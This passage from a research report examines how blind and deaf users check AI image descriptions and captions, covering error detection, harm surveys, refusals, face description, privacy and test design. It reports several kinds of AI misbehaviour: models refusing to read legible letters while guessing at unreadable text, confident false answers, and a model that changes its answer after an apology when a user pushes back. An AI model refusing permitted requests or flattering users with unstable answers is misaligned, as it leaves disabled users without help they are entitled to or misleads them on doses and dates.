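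People might do better or worse in daily life than these participants, who knew which 15 products they had and had been asked to look for mistakes. Both should have made the task easier, but the study deliberately included products that feel alike. A generative tool's longer answers give users more to check, but can also contain more mistakes that users miss.

In the VisionPal diary study, participants probably missed many of the generative AI's false answers. The researchers found something false in 122 answers, but participants gave low trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries they rated. One entry could include several answers, so these numbers are only a rough indication and don't give a detection rate. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that the low ratings mostly came from people who had acted on the answer straight away or asked a sighted person.

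### What each check can catch

Blind people have many ways of checking an answer, and most of them work well for some mistakes and not at all for others.

| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, weight, sound or smell | A few seconds | Anything that differs only in print or colour |
| Context and prior knowledge | Almost nothing | Plausible mistakes and unfamiliar subjects |
| Another photo | More time and effort | Mistakes the model makes every time |
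| A second app | More time, and often another company sees the photo | Mistakes both apps make |
| A barcode | Finding it, which can take minutes | Unlisted products, and details such as use-by dates |
| Acting on the answer | Whatever happens if it is wrong | Mistakes with delayed effects |
| A sighted person | Waiting, asking and some loss of privacy | That person's own mistakes |

Users can often catch errors quickly by touch. When an app suggested that a package might contain ice pops or ice cream bars, one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another rejected an app's description of a shirt as "light blue" because the material felt like that of their lavender one. In the VisionPal study, a man setting up a printer challenged the AI's claim that the printer had braille markings. Users can similarly tell coffee from cocoa by smell, but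 no sense except sight will reveal the dose printed on a box of tablets.

Users can most easily catch mistakes from context when the result is nonsense. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed people who automatically correct "dot corn" to "dot com" and "Heetos" to "Cheetos". But one interviewee's app read "10/01" on a form as a deadline of 1 October instead of 10 January. Both are valid dates, so nothing in the sentence revealed the mistake.

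Control panels pose a similar problem. A few of the Be My AI users that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they could not easily verify. Pressing a button to check the reading is reasonable on a microwave but risky on a gas cooker.

Taking more photos helps when glare or a bad angle caused the mistake. One of six people interviewed for Sakib, Zhang and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) usually takes three or four from different angles, and said, "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." More photos don't help with a mistake the model makes consistently. For Adnin and Das's *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (2024), researchers gave 19 blind people a stock photo of a man with a dog to try in Be My AI. The app consistently got wrong which hand held the man's cane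 and which held the dog's leash.

Checking with a second app may not show the user which answer is right. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees photographed a room with two apps and was left wondering whether an object was a clock or a hat. Matching answers can also mislead, because different apps may use the same model. In 2025, GPT-4o powered Be My AI and was also available in ChatGPT, so someone comparing the two could have been asking the same model twice.

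Some people check an answer by questioning the model. When one of Adnin and Das's participants asked Be My AI to prove that the dog in the stock photo was a guide dog, it replied that this was an assumption based on the white cane. The reply was useful because it separated what was in the picture from what the model had guessed. But when one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked whether a "hiking pole" was really a white cane, which it was, Be My AI repeated its mistake. A model may also change its answer too readily. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees described asking whether a shirt was really red and getting an apology and a new answer, maroon. At least one of those answers was inaccurate, but a blind user can't tell which.

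A barcode is better evidence than a second answer from the same model, because it leads to a record of the product. Another of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees scans the barcode first, then checks whether the AI also describes the can as beans. Scanning works less well for products missing from the database. A regular customer of a Mexican grocery told Alharbi and colleagues about spending about six minutes finding a barcode that Seeing AI then didn't recognise.

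### Why wrong answers sound right

People usually check an answer because something about it seems odd, and fluent, detailed answers often don't seem odd. Some of Adnin and Das's participants were sceptical of chatbots but trusted Be My AI's descriptions because they seemed "detailed enough". A detailed description from a person suggests that they looked carefully, but a model can just as easily generate false details. Be My AI described one participant's raincoat as having hearts and stars, when the pattern was clouds and raindrops.

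Users may judge a description's reliability by its detail or wording, and so miss errors. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who heard a single description and judged it unreliable most often cited a lack of detail. One participant thought a chart description was very reliable because it didn't include words like "perhaps", though it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

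Trust also grows with use. One VisionPal participant gradually stopped cross-checking as accurate answers accumulated. That is reasonable if the answers were accurate, but users can overestimate accuracy because they see only the mistakes they catch. If an app is wrong 20% of the time and its user catches half of the mistakes, it will seem wrong only 10% of the time. Hong and Kacorri asked their participants about each recognition app they regularly used, which gave 20 cases. In six cases the participant said the app had never misrecognised anything, and in nine cases the participant never checked its output.

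In the AFB survey, 8% of people who used AI descriptions called them extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate and 29% somewhat accurate. Among disabled users, 68% chose one of the top two ratings, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. This could be because many disabled users can't see the mistakes. But they also use the tools more often, and may have learned which tasks the tools do well.

For captions, the pattern was reversed. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 50% of disabled users called AI captions mostly accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. This is consistent with the first explanation, because about nine in ten of the disabled caption users could hear and so could often compare the captions with the speech.

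### Blaming the photographer

When users do notice a mistake, they often blame their own photo. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one interviewee told Sakib and colleagues, listing bad lighting and holding the phone too close or too far away. The researchers call this self-blame bias and argue that it protects the model from scrutiny.

Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but Adnin and Das found a similar pattern. All their participants first suspected that errors came from poor image quality or objects that were hard to make out. Some kept blaming the photo even when they hadn't taken it. When Be My AI mixed up the left and right hands in a stock photo, one woman wondered whether uploading had flipped the picture, which it hadn't.

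Users who suspect that their photo caused an error are often right, since blurred and badly framed photos make models much less accurate. In that case, retaking the photo is the right response. But if the photo was fine, they lose several more minutes retaking it and may believe the same wrong answer when the model repeats it. They may also keep trusting the model for other tasks it does badly, because they think the error was their fault.

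Garg and colleagues point out that people may also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a working model is inaccurate when a slow connection delays or prevents its answer. An app that reported "the label is blurred", "I can see the label but can't read it" or "the connection failed" would help with both problems. Sakib and colleagues recommend that apps clearly flag poor images, so that users can distinguish a problem with the photo from an error in the answer.

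### Who reports being hurt

The AFB survey asked people who used AI descriptions or captions whether the AI had made a mistake that hurt them.

| Group | People who said yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description users, blind or low-vision | 61 of 290 | 21% |
| Description users, sighted (disabled and nondisabled) | 29 of 332 | 9% |
| Caption users, deaf or hard of hearing | 13 of 54 | 24% |
| Caption users, hearing and disabled | 57 of 473 | 12% |
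| Caption users, nondisabled | 14 of 315 | 4% |

(Hanuschock and Silverman give 15% for hearing disabled caption users. They may have left out people who skipped the question.)

Even with a random sample of 54, the true figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing people could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 37%. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them and nondisabled users.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people are hurt more often because they can't check the original and because some use the tools for higher-stakes jobs. Another likely reason is that they use them far more. About half of the blind and low-vision description users relied on them daily, compared with only 9% of the sighted ones. If each use carries the same small risk of harm $h$, the chance of being hurt at least once in $n$ uses is

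$$P=1-(1-h)^n$$

As an invented example, suppose 9% of people who use a tool once a week are hurt within a year, a risk of about 0.18% per use, or one in 550. At the same risk per use, 48% of people who used the tool every day would be hurt within the year. So the 21% figure doesn't show that blind people run a higher risk per use of a description tool, and their risk per use could even be lower. But the survey does suggest that more blind users end up hurt, which matters whatever the risk per use.

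Self-reports also leave out harm that people never trace back to the tool. Someone who feels ill after taking the wrong tablets may blame the illness they were treating. On the other hand, the survey's examples include near misses. One person used AI to read and fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and a human check caught errors that would have caused "serious tax filing mistakes". Even a near miss can make someone less independent. The person whose app turned the directions for an ointment into directions to chew tablets also caught the mistake, but stopped using AI for such jobs and now always confirms with a human.

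The harms from caption errors were practical and social. The participant whose captions gave the wrong date for a naturalisation ceremony could have missed the final step to citizenship. Another was distressed when captions falsely showed a coworker using a racial slur. A third wrote that one skipped word "almost killed my dog", but didn't explain how.

A deaf reader can ask the speaker to confirm a caption, but has no reason to unless it looks wrong. The reader might doubt a caption that has a friendly colleague using a racial slur, but probably wouldn't question a wrong date.

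### Comparing nine descriptions

Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a prototype that does some of this checking automatically. It looks for claims on which several AI answers differ.

1. The prototype sends the photo and question to three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), three times each. Repeating the question shows how much one model's answer varies by chance, and using different models can expose a mistake that one of them makes every time.
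2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, breaks the nine descriptions into separate claims, such as "the shirt is red".
3. It groups the claims about the same thing and joins conflicting ones with "or". In one example, a coffee table's top was marble in five answers, glass in three and wood in one. The user can hear these counts, percentages or phrases such as "poorly supported", or turn them off.
4. It then writes a short summary of what the models agreed on, where they disagreed and what only some of them mentioned.

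Chen and colleagues tested this with 15 blind people, six of whom could perceive light. They chose nine difficult images, including a map, a chart, poor photos of medication and images that raised questions of taste. Each participant heard a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version with its summary for the remaining three. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion.

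| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims participants called unreliable | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Of these, incorrect | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Called unreliable by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description, and nine times as many incorrect ones. False alarms rose from five to 13, but fell from 21% to 11% of all flagged claims.

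When participants had several descriptions, disagreement between them was the reason for doubting about 95% of the claims they questioned. This reason didn't depend on how confident a description sounded. The 4.9-fold difference doesn't mean that users would catch 4.9 times as large a share of an app's mistakes, because nine descriptions presumably contain more mistakes than one.

Disagreement between models can also make users doubt a correct answer. One participant questioned a claim about Romania on a map because only some models had mentioned it. The claim was right, and the other models had picked out different countries. A tool that distinguished omissions from contradictions might avoid some of these false alarms.

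Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing the variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Most found the full list too much to remember while listening. The method also has to generate and combine nine answers, which makes it slower and more expensive. A photo of a bank statement would go to three companies instead of one. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a medicine label than for a tin of soup, and most of the images participants brought to try were high-stakes, including a tornado's path and medical information.

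### When the models agree and are wrong

Comparing answers from several models can't reveal a mistake that they all make. If three models each misread 20% of labels and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of labels. When they agree, the answer will be wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each model's mistakes have a common cause, such as glare that makes a 3 look like an 8. All three models make the same mistake on 10% of labels. On the rest, each model independently has a one-in-nine chance of error. Each model still misreads 20% of labels overall, but when all three agree, they are now wrong about 14% of the time. Agreement reduces the risk only slightly, though it may greatly increase the user's confidence.

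Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often all the models made the same mistake, which probably varies by task. Models trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake, such as identifying any dog beside a white cane as a guide dog, and a missing or blurred digit affects them all.

A statement of confidence is quicker to hear than a comparison and requires only one model. Researchers have tried adding phrases such as "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong" to image descriptions. But Chen and colleagues point out that this requires probabilities that many commercial models don't reveal, and that a single figure can't show which claim in a long description is doubtful. A model could correctly identify a bar chart but be wrong about the highest bar.

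Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether confidence ratings would help. One, whose app had described a cat as a rattlesnake, would have liked to hear "10% rattlesnake". Another objected that an app can't measure its own accuracy because it has no original to compare its answer with. Developers can partly address this objection by testing the ratings on photos whose contents they know. If nine in ten answers rated 90% are right, the rating is reliable, at least for similar photos, but users still can't tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong.

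A sighted person in the room can catch mistakes that every model shares, because they can pick up a medicine bottle and look at it. A volunteer on a video call can ask the user to turn the bottle. Someone who sees only the original blurred photo has much less advantage over a model. For a dose or a legal deadline, a person who can look at the object or document itself is usually a better check than another AI answer, if the user can reach one in time.

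Checking for errors comes too late once an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps on the user's behalf, has paid a bill or sent a message. Sakib and colleagues warn that a mistake in the second of ten steps can carry through to the end without a blind user noticing. They recommend that agents ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. These requests would be much more useful if they included details the user could check. For example, a user asked "Shall I pay £850 to the water company?" might remember that the bill is usually £85, but "Shall I pay this bill?" would give them nothing to check.

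## Do warnings and refusals make users safer?

Warnings haven't stopped many blind people from using AI for tasks its makers rule out. In a 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, 39 said they would mostly or always use only AI to read a medicine label. Refusals are harder to ignore, but they are often misplaced. GPT-4o declined to read some legible letters, yet guessed confidently at text that was too unclear to read.

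### From advice to contract

Be My Eyes has warned its users since the first tests of Be My AI. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) records that Be My Eyes told testers not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. The testers already knew it made mistakes, and one complained that it had "very confidently" described a menu item that didn't exist.

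By 2026 this advice was part of Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), under which users "must not, and agree not to" rely on Be My AI for a prescription dosage, for food allergens or as the only basis for an action that could harm someone. Anyone who breaks the terms immediately loses the right to use the app. Users also waive legal claims over wrong answers, and the contract caps the company's liability at $10,000, although some countries and states may not allow such limits.

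The company urges people who ignore the ban to have a human review the AI's answer before they act on it. This is good advice, but the same contract makes it hard to follow within the app, because users also agree not to share health information except with a trusted member of their own Be My Eyes group or with a company's customer service. Read literally, the terms don't let a blind person alone with a new bottle of tablets ask either Be My AI or a volunteer for the dose.

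### Why people use AI for medicine labels anyway

In Garg and colleagues' survey, 39 people (45%) said they would mostly or always use only AI for medicine labels. The share was 37% for allergen information and 69% for ordinary food labels. When safety mattered most, 53% leaned towards human help. People were evidently more careful with medicines than with ordinary food, but the survey can't show whether the warnings contributed, because the researchers didn't compare people who had seen them with people who hadn't.

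Some respondents had already had trouble with medicines. One had heard drug names completely different from those on the packet. Another became suspicious and phoned the pharmacy only because a prescription was taking too long to finish. Yet more than half said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to check what AI told them about products.

People can use AI without trusting it too much. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes seven focus groups with 20 people who had a wide range of disabilities. Seventeen used generative AI, but none of the participants trusted it unconditionally. One called it "a means to an end" in a fundamentally inaccessible world. A student used AI to transcribe Zoom classes because the school provided no captions, and thought the alternative might have been retaking the course.

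Three participants didn't use generative AI. One objected to its energy and water use, and Johnson and colleagues point out that being able to refuse suggests she had other ways to get what she needed. Other participants shared her objections but kept using the tools.

The focus groups included only six blind or visually impaired people, so they explain the medicine-label result only indirectly. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence from interviews with 21 blind and low-vision Americans. One participant used AI to read a mammogram report instead of phoning a sister, who would have asked her husband, or making another appointment. Another needed to read a tax document at night and didn't want to wake the family or show it to a volunteer. This participant trusted AI less than family but more than volunteers.

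A third participant used Be My AI to read a pregnancy test because the result seemed too personal to ask anyone else about. The app reported a positive result several times, then a negative one after more photos, and the participant was relieved.

Nothing in the participant's account shows which answer was right. Stopping at the first welcome answer is risky, because an unreliable tool will probably give one eventually. Suppose a test is positive, and the app has an independent 20% chance of misreading each photo of it as negative. The chance of at least one negative answer in five photos is then $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. A user wouldn't learn this from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. An alert that the app's answers to the same question had changed would be more useful.

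### Do warnings inform users or shift responsibility?

The advice in Be My Eyes' warning is sound, since GPT-4o sometimes got doses wrong in the VisionPal diary study. The company also puts its safety advice near the top of the terms, in plain language. The warning is useful to someone who didn't know that AI invents things.

But the terms give no error rates, and they don't distinguish between reading a drug's name in large print and reading a dose in tiny print around a bottle. A person who already distrusts the tool and has nobody to ask learns very little from them. For that person, the terms mainly change who is liable for a mistake.

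The ban is reasonable in some ways, since Be My Eyes doesn't charge blind people for the app, it depends on other companies' models, and a lawsuit over a fatal overdose could threaten the whole service. But the contract also makes it easier not to find out how dangerous the tool is. Be My Eyes states that it hasn't tested its services for such high-risk uses. If nearly half of users would mainly rely on AI for medicine labels, this is a common use of the product despite the ban.

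A warning would probably help more if it came with the answer and gave the user something to do. Johnson and colleagues argue that simply refusing health questions fails people who can't easily see a doctor. They suggest that tools check their answers against reliable sources and help users reach a pharmacist or a telehealth service. For a medicine label, an app could read the drug's name, report that the second digit of the dose was unclear and offer to phone the pharmacy. It could also mention better tools, such as ScriptTalk, which some of Garg and colleagues' respondents use. ScriptTalk gets prescription details from a radio tag on the container, so it doesn't depend on a photo.

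### Refusing because of the content or the evidence

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted 59 questions that GPT-4o declined although the photo contained the answer. Of these, 28 were about text, which the model mostly declined to read because it treated the text as sensitive, and 15 were about identifying people or objects. The researchers had added no restrictions to VisionPal, so the refusals came from OpenAI's model.

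The refusals were also inconsistent. GPT-4o wouldn't read the details on one man's letter, but it transcribed another man's letter in full, including information about his salary. It repeatedly refused to describe gender or eye colour to one woman, while two other participants easily got descriptions of their own appearance. One man got past the restriction by accident when he mistyped a question about someone's looks as "Discord a man there".

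| Request | Does the photo contain the answer? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Read the name and address on a letter | Yes | Declined for one user, answered for another |
| Read text that is too unclear to make out | No | Guessed confidently |
| Give someone's eye colour | Usually | Repeatedly declined for one user |
| Guess a stranger's job | No | OpenAI set up GPT-4V, an earlier model, to decline |

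Refusing to answer protects the user from a wrong answer only when the evidence is poor. An AI tool is no more likely to misread a legible address than a legible cooking time, so refusing to read the address doesn't make the user safer in that respect.

The formula used earlier to compare tools can show when a model should decline. Suppose a refusal costs the user $c$, the same small amount of time and bother as an error they notice. An answer is then better than a refusal if

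$$pB-(1-p)\,[\,dc+(1-d)H\,]>-c$$

With the earlier values ($B=1$, $c=0.2$ and a 50% chance of noticing an error), the model should answer a question about soup if it has at least a 25% chance of being right. For a medicine label, where the harm from an unnoticed error is 100, the threshold would be about 98%. If a clear caveat made the user check, raising the chance of noticing an error to 90%, the medicine threshold would fall to about 89%. Using one threshold for every question would therefore make the model refuse too many questions about soup or answer too many about medicine.

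Users in the diary study asked for much the same thing. One wanted "best-effort estimates with caveats" instead of refusals, and another wanted the app to flag uncertain answers. Such caveats would work only if they appeared mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong. A caveat on every answer would soon become easy to ignore.

Refusing to read private letters mostly affects people who can't see well enough to read them. It may send them to a neighbour or a volunteer, who will then know what the letter says. The best argument for refusing is that the model can't determine whose letter it is, but a sighted person who has stolen a letter can read it without the model. Faces are a harder case, because sighted people usually can't name a stranger by looking either.

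### The dispute over describing faces

People testing Be My AI in 2023 wanted to know what they and others looked like, including people they met and relatives in old photos. At first the tool could tell them. Then, Deccan Herald reported, it stopped giving information about faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand. OpenAI was worried about privacy laws and biased descriptions. According to Biometric Update, the company also feared that the model might make inappropriate judgements about someone's gender or emotions, or invent a name for them.

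In September 2023 the app went from blurring faces to blocking every photo that contained one, according to David Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland. Some users had just heard descriptions of their children for the first time, and many were furious. Be My Eyes sided with them in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, published on 18 September 2023. The company wanted the tool to give the basic description that a sighted person gets "from just looking around", without identifying anyone.

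The descriptions came back the next day, shortly after Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy. Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened and learned only that the feature was currently working. People who had come to depend on the feature got no clear explanation for its loss or its return.

A week after the statement, OpenAI set out a compromise in which Be My AI would describe people's features but not name them. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI also had it decline questions such as "who is more dangerous?", which no one can answer from a photo of two people.

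This is a sensible line in principle, but models haven't kept to it reliably. Before the blackout, Be My AI had given Redmond someone's name without being asked. More recent complaints are mostly about too little information. Sharma and colleagues interviewed someone who wanted to post a photo but heard only that it showed "two people", with nothing about their gender, their skin tone or which friend was on the left.

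The case for describing people to blind users is that it gives them information sighted people in the room already have. Bystanders can object that a photo, unlike a glance, creates a copy that goes to at least one company. Redmond compares the problem to a taxi driver who doesn't want a dog in the car but has to accept a guide dog. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the driver knows the dog is there, while a bystander may never know about the photo.

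Be My Eyes' terms now require anyone who intentionally submits a photo of other people to guarantee that each of them has agreed to let AI process their face. A blind user could get this consent at a family dinner but not on a railway platform. The clause does little to protect a stranger on the platform, who won't know about the photo, and it puts the blind user in breach of contract for asking what is in front of them.

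### When glasses can supply the name

Android Authority, citing The New York Times, described plans for "Name Tag", a feature that would go beyond description by letting people wearing Meta's smart glasses identify whoever they were looking at. According to MacRumors (2026), Meta was considering whether the feature should identify only people the wearer knew through a Meta service, or also strangers with public accounts on sites such as Instagram. An internal document proposed launching it at a conference for blind people before a wider release, but this didn't happen.

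A WIRED investigation, summarised by Digital Trends, found that core parts of the system were already in software on millions of phones by January 2026. Meta later removed the code, according to *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026).

AFB called Meta's glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". Aboulafia, who works on disability rights and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, accuses Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for surveillance. Blind people are bystanders too, and they can't see the small light that shows when the glasses are recording. Disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and violence from partners, and face recognition could make both easier.

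Face recognition could still help blind people, for example by telling them which colleague had just walked into a meeting before that person spoke. Glasses could do this by recognising only people who had agreed to it, with the face data stored on the user's own phone. Adding everyone with a public Instagram account would mostly help wearers identify strangers, which sighted people can't normally do either.

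### Privacy from people and privacy from companies

Users want privacy from the people around them as well as from technology companies, and the two can conflict. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents said they would use only AI most or all of the time when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to ask someone. When data privacy mattered most, 47% said they would rely mainly on a human. One respondent called it a "catch-22", because an AI service might store the photo, but a person "could be sitting there copying down my information".

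This fits the AFB survey. Far fewer people preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive text if a technology company received the images than if the tool neither saved nor shared them. Many people probably liked the privacy rather than the AI itself. Hanuschock and Silverman add that a significant majority of disabled participants in the full survey considered privacy at least as important as the efficiency and independence that AI offers.

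Under Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), an outside AI provider processes each photo sent to Be My AI but can't keep it for other purposes or train models on it. Be My Eyes stores the photos and questions and can use them to improve its services, but not to train AI. Be My AI therefore matches neither situation in AFB's question.

The policy for calls to human volunteers is looser. Be My Eyes records these calls and may license the videos to other organisations, including for training AI, and has already provided some to Microsoft. It removes identifying file data and tries to exclude sensitive videos, but warns that a name spoken aloud or a prescription shown to the camera may still be passed on. Someone who shows a letter to a volunteer to keep it away from AI companies could therefore make it more likely to be used to train AI than if they had given a photo of it to Be My AI. Users can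 ask the company to delete their photos and videos.

Many of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees took their own precautions. One uploaded documents in several parts so that a single leak wouldn't expose everything. Another wouldn't let AI process photos of a friend's birthday at an expensive restaurant, for fear of losing disability benefits. A man who sorted his post with Seeing AI pointed out that he couldn't know a letter was private until the AI had read it, a problem that no such precaution solves.

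The interviewees' most common wishes included processing on their own device and a guarantee that companies would keep nothing. A model small enough to run on a phone is usually less accurate, but it wouldn't have to read the whole letter. It could report that an envelope seemed to come from a bank or a hospital. The user could then decide whether to send the contents to a better model, show them to a relative or wait for someone they trust.

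## What should be tested before release?

Before releasing a tool, its developer should know how often it gets important details wrong, how many of those mistakes users miss, and how the same people would manage without it. Be My Eyes, which hasn't tested its services for reading medicine labels, can't answer these questions about them. A developer could answer them by working through these steps in order:

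1. List the tasks people will use the tool for, including the ones the terms of use forbid, and estimate how much harm a mistake in each would do.
2. Collect photos or speech from the people who will use the tool.
3. Score critical details, such as a dose or a date, separately from the rest of the answer.
4. Report results by severity of impairment and by condition, such as blur or background noise.
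5. Measure how many mistakes users act on without noticing.
6. Compare the tool with the users' usual alternative on the same tasks.
7. Release the tool in stages, starting with the tasks where mistakes do least harm.
8. Record incidents after release, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

### Whose photos, and which details

The test photos should include illegible ones. Only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages were legible in research by Davis and colleagues, cited by Garg and colleagues. A release test that left out unidentifiable products, as Garg and colleagues' experiment did, could exclude more than half of its medicine photos. The right answer for these photos is that the label is unreadable, ideally with advice on taking a better picture.

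In the VisionPal study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues marked false answers separately from incomplete answers, refusals and technical failures. The same scheme would work for a release test, but the test should also include questions the photo can't answer and count a refusal to those as correct.

Garg and colleagues' marking of product names shows how strict to be about critical details. They forgave small spelling mistakes but failed a caption that called a 12-ounce can a 12-pack. The four markers didn't know which model had written each caption, and they first practised on 200 captions to check that they agreed. The team chose not to use an AI model as a marker because earlier research suggested it might be too lenient about small errors, such as confusing Coke Zero with Diet Coke.

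The critical details on a medicine label might be the drug's name, its strength, how many tablets to take and how often. If a tool gets each of these right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only 96% of the time. A developer that advertises 99% accuracy should therefore say whether it means 99% of details or 99% of labels.

Breaking the results down by group matters because a good average can hide very poor results for some people, as it would have for the speakers with severe dysarthria in the TORGO recordings. This breakdown requires a much bigger test, since each group needs enough readings of its own.

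### How many readings are enough?

Suppose a tool reads $n$ labels without a mistake. If its true error rate is $p$ and the readings are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a tool makes no mistakes in $n$ test readings, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about $3/n$. A developer can therefore claim an error rate under 1% after 300 readings without a mistake, or under 0.1% after 3,000. A single mistake raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would then need about 475 readings to claim a rate under 1%.

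The number of readings a task needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The table uses the earlier formula for whether a tool is better than doing nothing, again assuming that users notice half of the mistakes.

| Harm from an unnoticed mistake | Break-even error rate | Readings needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (soup tin) | 63% | 4 |
| 10 | 16% | 17 |
| 100 (medicine label) | 2% | About 150 |
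| 1,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

These are minimums. If the user could phone a pharmacist instead, the tool would have to meet a much stricter standard than "better than nothing".

The calculation also assumes that the readings are independent, which they aren't if a few people supply most of the photos. One person's photos tend to share a phone, a kitchen light, a way of holding packets and a set of favourite brands. If each person contributes $m$ photos, the number of independent photos they are worth is roughly

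$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With $\rho=0.1$, which is only an assumption, 300 photos from ten people are worth about 77 independent ones. If the tool reads all 300 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is then about 4%. With one photo each from 300 people, it would be 1%.

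In the VisionPal diary study, four of the 20 participants supplied 200 of the 551 entries. With the same $\rho$ and these unequal contributions, the 551 entries carry about as much information as 124 independent ones. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues weighted each participant equally when they reported what people used the app for, but weighted each question equally when they reported accuracy.

In speech recognition tests, the number of speakers can matter more than the number of recordings. A recogniser that works well for all ten people with severe dysarthria in a test could still fail for up to 26% of such people, and another thousand recordings from the same ten wouldn't change that.

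### Counting the mistakes users miss

Measuring undetected errors is harder because a good tool makes few errors. Researchers need about 96 errors to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that users notice. A tool with a 2% error rate would have to give about 4,800 answers to produce that many.

Researchers could plant mistakes instead. For example, 48 people could each check 20 medicine packets, and the app would give each person two wrong answers. The participants would have to agree to this beforehand, the packets would have to be dummies, and the researchers would reveal the wrong answers at the end. As in Hong and Kacorri's experiment, people would be looking for mistakes, so the result would be close to a best case.

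Asking participants what they would do next is better than asking how much they trust the answer. Someone who says they trust an answer "somewhat" might phone the pharmacy, or might take the tablets, which is dangerous if the answer is wrong.

### Nine behaviours to test

Users want more than accuracy from a tool. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours that make up a "visual assistant" skill. The table adds a possible test for each, some adapted from their examples.

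| Behaviour | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual wording | The description of a pizza doesn't call it delicious-looking |
| Adapting how it communicates | After the user asks for one-sentence answers, the next ten are one sentence long |
| Working towards the user's goal | If the user is looking for the oven's temperature dial, the answer starts with the dial |
| Guidance on photo quality | By following the instructions, the user captures a hidden label within two more photos |
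| Best-effort answers with caveats | If a drug's name is clear but its dose is blurred, the answer gives the name and flags the dose |
| Awareness of the user's situation | Once the user mentions having only one hand free, the instructions need only one hand |
| Privacy protection | The tool warns that an address is in view, then reads it if the user wants |
| Openness about uncertainty | Across 200 photos, answers with caveats are wrong more often than answers without |
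| Handing over | When the tool lacks the knowledge to help, the user reaches a manual or a person who has it |

Seven of the nine tests draw on the diary study. The other two, privacy protection and handing over, come only from earlier research. Nobody has yet shown that people miss fewer errors when they use a tool that passes all nine, so these tests should supplement the accuracy test.

Some of the researchers' examples could also be better. Their model answer about a chocolate cake tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens, which a blind user may need the tool to read. Their answer about fruit is more useful because it suggests checking ripeness by touch and smell.

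The right pass mark can differ between users. One diary participant wanted a lot of detail about his clay sculptures, while another preferred apps that needed less prompting. A single limit on answer length would not suit both of them.

### Testing tools that help people speak

Testers can't check what an AAC tool produces against a correct answer, because only the user knows what they meant to say. Researchers often have people copy set phrases instead, which makes mistakes easy to count but isn't how people talk. Frisch and colleagues propose measuring several things together, including whether the message matches the user's intent.

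Researchers could measure intent by recording how often users correct a suggestion and how often they accept one that is only close to what they meant. Users could later review their own logs and rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much agency they had kept. To measure effort, researchers could count switch presses and use a standard workload questionnaire. They could also test whether the user achieved something, such as getting a request across.

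Testing a device in conversation requires its own measures. Frisch and colleagues suggest timing how long the device takes to signal that a user wants to speak, then asking the other person whether the timing felt natural. Diaries kept over a longer period could show whether the system still suits users whose needs change with fatigue or illness.

These measures can conflict. A system that writes whole replies would do well on speed and switch presses even if the user accepted half of the replies out of tiredness. Its correction rate would also look good, because a tired user would leave those replies uncorrected. Only the later review of the logs is likely to reveal the problem, but it is also the most intrusive measure because the logs contain private conversations.

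Frisch and colleagues also recommend testing words that are hard to predict, such as names and passwords. Researchers can ask people to copy phrases with rare words, or to write something they expect the system to get wrong. A system that does well on everyday phrases may still make typing a new doctor's name very slow.

### A trial of AI, a person and an older tool

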